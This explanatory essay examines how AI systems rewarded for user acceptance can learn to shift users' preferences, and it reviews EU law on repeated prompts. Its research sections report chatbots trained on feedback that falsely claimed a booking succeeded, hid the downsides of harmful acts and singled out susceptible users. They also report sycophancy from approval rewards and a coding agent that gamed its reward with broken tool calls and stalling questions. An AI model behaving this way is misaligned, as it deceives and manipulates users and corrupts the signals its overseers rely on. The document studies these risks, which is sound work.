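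Training pushes the system towards the highest expected total reward, *r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₙ, where *n* is the number of rounds it takes into account. The total does not include the user's disposition, meaning anything that affects their answer, such as opinions, trust or tiredness, so the system receives no penalty for changing it. The reward for a yes is the same whether the user has changed their mind or has stopped reading the prompts.

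### Ten rounds with two suggestions

Suppose the system can make one of two suggestions in each round. The user wants suggestion A and accepts it with probability 0.6 every time. The user does not want suggestion B and at first accepts it with probability 0.2, but each exposure raises that probability by 0.2, up to 0.9.

| Round | Chance of accepting B | Expected total for B so far | Expected total for A so far |
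|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| 6 | 0.9 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 7.4 | 6.0 |

A system that counts only the next round picks A, because 0.6 is more than 0.2. One that counts all ten rounds picks B, because 7.4 is more than 6.0. B's total passes A's in the sixth round, so a system that counts five rounds or fewer would pick A.

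Penalising rejections does not solve the problem. Cursor's simplified reward lowers each total by 0.25 per round, which over ten rounds leaves B with 4.9 and A with 3.5. If B were the only suggestion available, a system that maximised the next round's reward would not show it, but one that maximised the ten-round total would show it despite the early loss.

A system that looks only one step ahead is not completely safe either. If it tries B three times while experimenting, the user's chance of accepting B rises to 0.8, which makes B the better choice even for the next round alone.

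The incentive depends on repetition making the user more likely to accept B. If repetition has no effect, B earns only 2.0 over ten rounds and the incentive disappears. If each exposure irritates the user and lowers the chance of acceptance by 0.05, B earns 0.5. B beats A over ten rounds only if each exposure raises the chance by at least 0.093. Over 100 rounds, an increase of about 0.008 per exposure is enough, provided that the chance keeps rising to 0.9.

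Most of the effects measured so far are much smaller than the one in the example. Pillai and colleagues fitted a curve to moral judgements of headlines, and on it ratings shift by about 1.8 points out of 100 between one view and ten. If the chance of accepting B rose by the same number of percentage points, B would earn only about 2.1. The effect could also be negative, as when people's liking for warm chatbots fell over four weeks.

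Inattention may matter more than persuasion. In Vance and colleagues' experiment on security warnings, acceptance of risky apps rose by roughly half a percentage point per warning when the warning's design stayed the same. At that rate, B would not overtake A within 100 rounds, but a system rewarded for acceptance would have counted every careless approval as a success.

### How the theory developed

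Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman (2018) described the danger in *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users*, before chatbots were widespread. They distinguished steering a single action from "second-order effects", which are lasting changes in what users believe or value after long use. For example, someone clicks on a political article and the recommender offers similar ones. Reading these changes the person's views, which leads them to click on more extreme articles. They pointed out that clicks don't show whether a system that learns from them is meeting a need or exploiting a weakness. They also said there was too little evidence to settle whether repeated use could produce addictive changes.

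Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether designers can prevent such effects by making a system short-sighted. In one test, a program chose between two moves each round. One move earned an extra half point in that round but reduced the next round's score by a full point. Programs trained only on the current round's reward nearly always took the extra half point, as intended.

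The researchers then added an outer layer of training, which ran many copies of the program and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. Many programs now gave up the half point. Copies whose earlier moves had left them in a good position scored higher, so the outer layer favoured programs whose moves raised later rewards, even though each was still training on immediate reward.

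A company might create a similar outer layer without noticing if it tries several versions of an assistant for a month and keeps the one with the most accepted suggestions. In the ten-round example, a version that happened to keep suggesting B would win by 7.4 accepted suggestions to 6.0, even if no version had been trained to plan ahead.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender, with readers programmed to become more interested in any topic it put at the top. The outer layer made the readers' interests change faster and further. This shows that training can exploit a drift in interests, but not that real readers drift in this way. Moving programs between environments, so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence, largely fixed the problem in the simple tests but not in the news simulation.

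### Changing people so that they are easier to satisfy

An induced preference shift is a change that a system causes in what people want. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) simulated users whose tastes could move towards whatever was easier to satisfy. Users with certain tastes chose more predictably, so a recommender could get more engagement from them.

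The researchers compared a recommender that looked one step ahead with one that planned for long-term engagement. They scored the items users chose in three ways: by users' tastes at the time, by their original tastes, and by the tastes they would have developed if they had seen random recommendations.

| Recommender | Score by tastes at the time | Score by original tastes | Score by tastes after random recommendations |
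|---|---|---|---|
| One step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender scored best on the measure companies usually track, but its choices had slightly negative value when judged by users' original tastes. The one-step recommender shifted tastes in the same direction, but less strongly. The penalty prevented most of the shift but reduced engagement by about 30%.

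In practice, a company can't observe people's tastes directly, so Carroll and colleagues trained a model to infer them from past choices. It ranked the recommenders correctly but overestimated the score of the unpenalised long-term one, giving it 1.28 when the true score, judged by people's original tastes, was −0.08. The researchers also chose a setting in which a recommender could do better by shifting people's tastes, and they say that not all real settings would be like this.

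*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves a more general result for a simple case in which influence can permanently change a person's state of mind. If the average reward available after the change is higher than the best available without it, a system that counts rewards over enough rounds will cause the change. The same reasoning applies to the ten-round example, where B eventually earns 0.9 per round and A never earns more than 0.6.

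Shortening the period over which a system counts outcomes can remove this incentive, but it can create others. Clickbait gets a click immediately but damages trust later, so a system has a reason to avoid it only if it counts the later losses.

### Manipulation learned from feedback

Language models can learn more elaborate tactics than a recommender that only picks items from a list. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained small models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

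In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a trip but the booking tool failed. Simulated users tended to react badly when told of an error, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk them out of travelling. In another setting, simulated users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as try smoking. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and users went ahead much more often. This comes close to the model of repeated suggestion, because the chatbot gained by changing what users did. But the simulated users were designed to enjoy the harmful action and rate the chatbot more highly afterwards, which the researchers acknowledge is unrealistic.

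The model could also single out susceptible users. In simulated therapy conversations, only 2% of users rewarded encouragement of harmful behaviour. The model learned to recognise them from their background information and gave everyone else appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxicity were no worse than before training. An average acceptance rate could similarly hide a system that puts pressure only on the few people likely to give in.

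Safeguards had mixed results. In the therapy setting, harmful behaviour remained common even when safety examples made up to 75% of the training data. In the booking setting, when another AI filtered out harmful conversations, the model stopped falsely telling users that their bookings had succeeded but learned to steer them away from booking, which is harder to detect.

These conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, so they do not test the incentive to influence someone over many rounds. Williams and colleagues tried training over up to ten steps, but the training was unstable and did not make the models significantly more harmful. They attributed this to the training method and expected manipulation to become more effective as methods improved.

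*Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) builds on this work. It includes a test in which simulated users ask whether a delusional idea is true, and their past conversations reveal whether they trust AI or are sceptical of it. The method improves the model's written instructions instead of adjusting the model itself, in the hope that people can read any manipulative strategy that training produces.

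### Learning from real users

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic, so that it validated people's doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training rewards. The company thought this change, combined with others, had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Some expert testers felt something was off, but a trial with a small number of users looked positive, so OpenAI released the update. It began reversing the update within days.

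The episode supports one part of the theory, that rewarding approval can help make a system more agreeable than is good for its users. The other part is that users' own views or habits change, but OpenAI did not report whether they did.

Cursor has since extended its approach from short suggestions to Composer, a coding agent that carries out whole tasks, and can release a new version every five hours. According to a summary by daily.dev, a site for programmers, the agent's edits lasted longer and users sent fewer dissatisfied replies. But the agent also learned to make broken requests to its tools to avoid negative rewards, and to ask unnecessary questions to put off editing. These tricks affected its score rather than programmers' preferences, but they show that a system trained on real users can find ways to earn reward that its designers did not intend.

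Systems that learn each person's preferences may be able to influence people more. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) favours such systems but warns of the risk of "preference laundering", in which a system gradually shifts people's preferences towards commercial or political ends and then appears to be serving their wishes. The paper does not report that this has happened.

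### What simulated users cannot establish

In a simulation, the researchers, or the language model playing the user, supply the function *f* in step 4. Simulations can therefore show what a system would learn if repetition changed people in a particular way, but not whether repetition has that effect.

Language models also simulate people poorly. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 real participants across 165 tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative, lacked realistic frustration and gave more positive feedback than the real participants. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) tested 24 simulators on coding and writing and found that they did not reflect the variety of real behaviour.

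These faults matter especially for repeated suggestions. An overly cooperative simulator may make it look easy to persuade people to choose B, and one that never shows frustration won't show when a sixth request backfires. A system trained on such simulated users could also carry habits it learned from them into its dealings with people. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) examines how the choice of simulator affects the assistant trained with it, and notes that most such training still relies on language models role-playing users.

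Williams and colleagues argue that their results matter even if most real users are nothing like the simulated ones, because a model can learn to target a small minority. Their argument is a good reason to take the risk seriously, but it doesn't show how many people are susceptible or whether repetition makes them more so. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real people about whether answers were correct, which is evidence of deception but not of a lasting change in what people want.

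### Whose preferences should count

Suppose a user dislikes an option at first but likes it after ten rounds of suggestions. Whether the system served this person well or manipulated them depends on which of their preferences count, a moral question that even perfect data would not settle.

If the chance of acceptance stands for how much the user values a suggestion, the better option in the ten-round example depends on which of the user's preferences are used to judge it. Ten rounds of B are worth 7.4 by the user's preferences at each moment, 2.0 by their original preferences and 9.0 by their final ones. Ten rounds of A are worth 6.0 by all three, so only the original preferences favour A.

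Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers in their 2024 paper.

| Preferences that count | Main cost |
|---|---|
| Those the user has at each moment | The system gains by making the user easier to please |
| Those the user has at the end | The system can use any influence that leaves the user satisfied |
| Those the user had at the start | The system may hold the user to old views |
| Those the user would have developed without the system | The system can't help the user improve on that path, and may still influence them in unwanted ways |
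| Current ones, if the system leaves their development unchanged | The system may be able to do almost nothing |
| Current ones, looking only one step ahead | The system is less capable, and some harmful influence still pays off at once |
| One set that the designers consider correct | Someone has to decide which set that is |
| All those the user could come to have, if each favours the system's actions over inaction | Inaction may be the only option left |

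Relying on a person's original preferences can also go wrong, even if it seems the safest choice for someone who has refused a request. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that followed his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) similarly argues that, as a society's values change, systems tied to people's past preferences will suit those people less and less.

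The last answer in the table requires a person's earlier and later selves all to agree, so there is no need to choose between them. It would allow a tutor to change a student in ways that every version of the student would welcome. It would rule out repeating the contacts request if the user who first refused would rather have no assistant than one that kept asking. But all eight answers depend only on what the user wants, not on what the friends in the user's contacts want.

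*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting how much a system influences a person's preferences, without deciding which preferences are correct. It compares how the preferences develop with the system and under a baseline, then limits both the size of any single shift and the total difference over time. If the baseline in the ten-round example is a user who never sees B, the differences in the chance of accepting B add up to 5.4, which a total limit of 1 would rule out. The total limit could also catch a system that moved someone by less than a percentage point at a time, which a limit on single shifts might miss.

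Someone still has to choose the limits and the baseline, and acceptance logs alone aren't enough to tell whether a system has stayed within those limits. That would also require a control group and ratings collected outside the prompts.

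## Design and legal rules for systems that ask repeatedly

Companies and lawmakers can limit repeated requests without knowing whether repetition changes minds, because repeated asking gets consent even from people whose views stay the same. Researchers have tested some of the possible measures, while others are proposals based on related findings.

| Measure | Closest evidence | Standing |
|---|---|---|
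| Remember a refusal | Prompts to reconsider led more people to give up data when they signed up for a mock video service | Tested within one session |
| Limit renewed requests | Acceptances add up by chance alone as requests continue | Reasoned proposal |
| Let the user set the goal | HeartSteps users chose when prompts could arrive, but the trial did not compare this with times the researchers chose | Reasoned proposal |
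| Make reversal easy | Some people signed up for a data-protection plan by accident | Reasoned proposal |
| Withhold suggestions at random | Micro-randomised trials of exercise prompts | Tested as a way to measure effects |
| Measure attitudes after a pause | Surveys weeks or months after a conversation with a chatbot | Tested as a way to measure effects |

### Making a refusal last

Software can store a refusal as easily as an acceptance. *Investigation*, Mohanlal's study for the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom, examined six large platforms. When users chose a feed that did not rely on profiling, TikTok and Snapchat saved the choice, but Facebook returned to the profiled feed each time they reopened the app. Every few days, however, Snapchat asked users who had turned off notifications to turn them back on, though it could presumably have saved that choice too.

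A system that stores a refusal should also define which later requests it covers. In the contacts example, the refusal should cover the same request in new words or under a new feature name. But if a user refuses to let a coding agent delete one file, the agent should still ask before deleting a different one, because that is a new decision. Dropping pointless prompts may also help people notice the important ones, since getting used to routine notifications makes people less responsive to security warnings too.

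A company could also cap the number of requests. If each request has an independent 5% chance of success, 93% of users would agree within a year of weekly prompts, compared with about 10% after two prompts. The evidence doesn't point to a particular cap, because the curves for repeated headlines and advertisements come from people who hadn't refused a request. A more defensible rule might be to ask again only when something relevant has changed, for example if the assistant can now match contacts on the phone without uploading them.

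Users could decide when the system may ask again by choosing "never", "ask me in a month" or "ask when I look for a friend". They could also tell the assistant what they want from it, so that the company could measure success by something other than how many suggestions they accept. This would help less if users had to choose from a list of goals that the company wrote to suit its own products.

Easy reversal matters because a company normally stops asking after a yes. Suppose that each week a share *p* of the users who have a feature off turn it on, and a share *q* of those who have it on turn it off. The share of users with the feature on eventually settles at:

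*p* ÷ (*p* + *q*)

Suppose each request persuades 5% of the users who have a feature off to turn it on. If the off switch is so well hidden that nobody uses it, everyone ends up with the feature on. If 20% of the users who have it on turn it off between requests, only about a fifth have it on in the long run. These figures are invented, but they show that the difficulty of reversing a choice can matter as much as the number of requests. A company could also ask people to confirm a yes a week later and turn the feature off if they don't reply. If the feature uploads contacts, turning it off would also have to delete the numbers already uploaded.

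### Measuring what the prompts do

A company that withholds a prompt from some users at random can see how many would have turned the feature on anyway. It could also compare users who get one prompt with users who get many, which most of the research doesn't do. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of *d* standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level, it would need about 15.7 ÷ *d*² people in each of two groups. An effect of 0.034 SD, the size that Velez and colleagues found for covert persuasion, would require about 13,600 people per group. A company with millions of users can run a study that large, but few academic teams can recruit enough people.

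Users lose little when a system withholds a company's own offer, but missing a reminder to take medicine could harm them, so withholding doesn't suit every prompt.

The company could also survey people's attitudes some weeks after the last prompt. These answers are safer as an outside check than as training data, because a system rewarded for later approval would also be rewarded for changing what people approve of.

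EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, proposes that services log their design decisions, run fairness tests and give users a dashboard of the nudges they receive and how the service personalises them. Outsiders would need access to the logs to verify them. The dashboard would protect people only if knowing about a nudge helps them resist it.

### Two tests of warnings

Warnings did not reduce the influence of biased autocomplete, but a short warning worked much better against a chatbot that argued openly. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Participants rated their view on a political topic, then talked for at least three exchanges with an AI instructed to change it. The AI was GPT-4.1 in the first experiment, which covered housing, and Grok 4.5 in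 the second, which covered one of 15 topics per conversation. Before the conversation, some participants read that AI models can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate and may present information selectively.

The warning reduced the change in people's views by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 59%), averaged across the percentage reductions in different parts of the experiments. On a 100-point scale, the average reduction was 2.06 points, while people without a warning moved by an average of 8.42 points, which would make the reduction about a quarter. The two averages weight the experiments differently, so a quarter is not a better estimate than a half, but the size of the benefit does depend on how one combines the results.

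General trust in generative AI did not fall significantly. In the second experiment, some people also learned which side the AI would argue, but knowing this protected them no better than the general warning.

The two tests differ in several ways that could explain the contrast. In most of Orchinik and Rand's conversations, the AI contradicted an opinion the person had stated minutes earlier, so a warned person had a clear position to defend. The autocomplete assistant put its arguments into the sentences people were writing, weeks after they had given their views.

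The autocomplete experiment may also have been too small to detect a partial benefit. If its 1,097 participants were split evenly among four groups, it could reliably detect a difference of about 0.24 standard deviations between any two. The earlier autocomplete experiment found an effect of roughly a third of a standard deviation, and halving that would produce a difference of only 0.17. Asking for people's views beforehand made the test more sensitive than this calculation assumes, but the experiment could still have missed a modest improvement.

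Orchinik and Rand measured opinions right after one conversation, and some warned participants may have reported less change because they didn't want to seem gullible. Neither test measured the effect of seeing the same warning every week. A permanent label on an assistant might become less effective over time, as the unchanging app-permission warnings did.

### Repetition that people want

A reminder to take medicine is useful because it recurs. The person who set it has already agreed to later alerts, and dismissing one at breakfast usually means "not yet". The same is true of many exercise prompts. A system that treated each dismissal as a permanent refusal would usually stop reminders the person still wants.

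Repeating an unsolicited request may also sometimes be justified. Some people who decline a prompt are willing but busy, and others refuse for a reason that later disappears. For example, a person might refuse to share their location at home but want to share it while travelling. A strict ban on second requests would disadvantage these people.

Someone who asks for help with a goal has not agreed to every way of pursuing it. For example, a person who wants reminders to walk has not asked for messages that make them feel guilty, or for weekly offers of running shoes. Goals also change, so an app could occasionally ask whether the reminders are still welcome and stop them if the person doesn't answer.

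### Whether an easy exit preserves freedom

Critics of repeated nudging object that the company treats a refusal as an obstacle instead of respecting the person's decision. If the second request offers no new reason, it can succeed only because the person's mood or attention has changed, or because they are tired of refusing.

The usual reply comes from *Nudge* (2008), in which the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that a nudge leaves people free because it removes no options and is easy to avoid. Jakubek (2026) notes in *The Legal Uncertainty of the Regulatory Regime Governing Online Choice Architecture* that no interface can present choices without steering people to some degree. Defenders can therefore argue that influence alone can't make a design wrong.

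The reply works well for a single choice. A user who sees a preselected option and changes it once loses a few seconds. It works less well for the weekly contacts prompt, because the prompt returns every week until the user says yes. Suppose a user wants to refuse and taps the right button 99% of the time. After a year of weekly prompts, the chance that they have refused every one is 0.99⁵², or 59%. After three years it is 21%.

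A company can choose not to repeat a question that the user has already answered, so the argument that influence is unavoidable is also a weak defense of repeated prompts. That argument applies better to a screen's layout, since every screen must have one.

Defenders could answer that the user can delete the app, but that is hard for someone who depends on the assistant for other things, so the company can keep the annoying prompt without losing that user. The reply is convincing again if one tap on "never ask again" works permanently. A permanent refusal preserves the user's freedom with little burden on anyone except a company that was relying on mistakes or weariness.

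The cookie-banner experiment found no clear rise in acceptance, so the evidence that repeated requests wear people down is weaker than critics sometimes suggest. But people can reasonably resent answering the same question 50 times even if they never give in. When the European Commission consulted the public on new consumer rules in 2025, respondents complained of "click fatigue", according to Agence Europe's *European citizens want Commission to take stronger action to regulate addictive designs*. They chose to take part, so they may have been more annoyed than most people.

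An easy exit for the user also does nothing for the friends in the contacts example, who have no button to press.

### Article 25 of the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act regulates online intermediaries such as social networks and marketplaces. Article 25(1) bans platforms from designing or running interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or that otherwise materially distort or impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. Article 25(3) lets the European Commission issue guidelines on how this ban applies to specific practices. It lists three, including repeatedly asking users to make a choice they have already made, especially through pop-ups that interfere with using the service.

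Mohanlal reads the passage as a specific prohibition and considers Snapchat's recurring notification prompts a likely breach. On a narrower reading, the passage only authorises guidelines, so a repeated request is illegal only if it also meets the test in Article 25(1). Recital 67, part of the law's introductory explanation, gives some support to the first reading because it includes repeated requests among the practices that platforms should not use. But it also says that the rules should not stop platforms from offering users new or additional services.

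The narrower reading fits the wording better. Recitals help courts interpret an article, but they can't create a prohibition on their own. The two readings may often lead to the same result, since a pop-up that blocks the screen every few days after a clear refusal would be hard to defend under either. They differ most over a polite second request several months later. Jakubek writes that the EU's approach, including this ban, has left "considerable ambiguities".

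Article 25 is also limited to online platforms, which store information and spread it to the public at their users' request. A phone assistant that answers its owner privately does not fit that definition, but one built into a social network could be covered as part of the network's interface. The article exempts most small companies.

Article 25(2) excludes practices covered by the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the EU's main law on how businesses treat consumers, or by the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). If "covered" means anything within the scope of those laws, Article 25 applies to little, because the directive applies to nearly all commercial dealings with consumers. Article 25 applies to much more if "covered" means only what those laws already forbid. A prompt to buy something would normally raise questions under the directive, and a request for contacts would do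 so under the GDPR.

Under Article 7(3) of the GDPR, withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it, so the proposed easy reversal is already a legal duty where a company relies on consent. The user's friends also have rights over their own data, and the user's tap does not give consent on their behalf. The directive lists "persistent and unwanted solicitations" by telephone, email or other remote media as always unfair, but this applies less clearly to a prompt inside an app than to a phone call.

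In February 2025, the Higher Regional Court of Bamberg, in Germany, ruled on a website that promoted insurance while people were ordering tickets, according to the law firm Heuking (2026). The court found the combination of loaded framing, nagging and a misleading label on the reject button unlawful. Because it judged the three together, the case doesn't establish that nagging alone would be unlawful.

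### Article 5 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act does reach private assistants, but it sets a much higher threshold. Article 5(1)(a), which has applied since February 2025, bans an AI system if all of these conditions hold:

1. The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. The aim or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
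3. This causes someone to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
4. The result is significant harm to that person, another person or a group, or such harm is reasonably likely.

Article 5(1)(b) also bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation, but only where significant harm results or is reasonably likely. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

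The weekly contacts prompt would probably not meet the first condition, because it asks openly. It would probably not meet the fourth either, because sharing a phone number seldom causes significant harm, even when harm to the friends is counted. The law firm Goodwin concludes in *From dark patterns to fair play* that chatbots face minimal obligations under the Act unless they are explicitly manipulative.

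A stronger case would be a chatbot like the one in the simulations by Williams and colleagues, which learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the few users who would reward it. Even then, lawyers could dispute whether a tactic is "purposefully" manipulative if it came from training and nobody chose it. Under Recital 29, the company need not have intended the harm, but that doesn't fully settle whether the technique was purposefully manipulative.

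The harm threshold is also hard to apply to repeated suggestions, because each one may have very little effect. Recital 29's passage on the exploitation of vulnerable people includes harms "accumulated over time", so regulators have some basis for looking at a whole series of interactions. They would still have to show that the series caused significant harm, and the companies hold most of the records they would need.

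### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission's proposed *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), published on 11 November, would deal with nagging more directly. It would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. The Commission argues that the directive predates the "data and attention economy" and the spread of personalisation.

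Article 10 of the proposal is worded much like Article 25 of the DSA, but it covers every business that offers consumers an online interface. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that this would close the gap left by the DSA's limited scope. The ban would therefore apply to the makers of phone assistants and chatbots even if they run no platform.

An annex lists ten deceptive designs that would be illegal in all circumstances. They include repeated attempts to make people reverse their decisions (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026, *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*) and nagging pop-ups (Stanciuc, 2026, *Digital Fairness Act*). The Commission could extend the list without a new law. For listed practices, regulators would no longer have to show that a particular prompt had distorted anyone's choice, which is useful because researchers have found it hard to isolate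 the effect of repetition.

CCIA Europe (2025), a trade association for technology companies, argued during the consultation that new rules are unnecessary because existing consumer law is comprehensive, and that the EU should concentrate on enforcing it. DSA Observatory (2026), a research project on the DSA, considers that law's scope and enforcement insufficient. Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises EDRi, accepts that existing law often forbids these designs but says they have spread anyway because regulators had to prove unfairness through complex assessments.

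The proposal is less strict about features that encourage compulsive use, such as autoplay and some interactions with AI. Companies would mainly have to provide an off switch. The Commission considered requiring such features to be off by default, but rejected this partly because it would disrupt business models and the consumer experience. Domínguez de Olazábal fears a repeat of cookie banners, with a new set of confusing controls. If users had to find a separate switch in every app, or set it again after each update, the law would create another opt-out that people have to repeat. A single setting that covered every app and persisted after updates would avoid much of this.

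Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) note in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that another clause would treat continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision", the kind of choice that consumer law protects. A regulator could then challenge a companion chatbot that answers a goodbye with a manipulative plea to stay, even if the user bought nothing.

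It is harder to say how the rules would apply to varied suggestions that lean the same way. Regulators would probably have to rely on the general ban in Article 10 and on evidence from many conversations. Sibony and colleagues leave open whether the proposal would protect consumers well enough when they deal with AI agents.

In early December 2026, the Digital Fairness Act was still a proposal. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, must agree on a text and may change any of these provisions. As drafted, the rules would apply 12 months after the law enters into force, and the Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover for widespread infringements.
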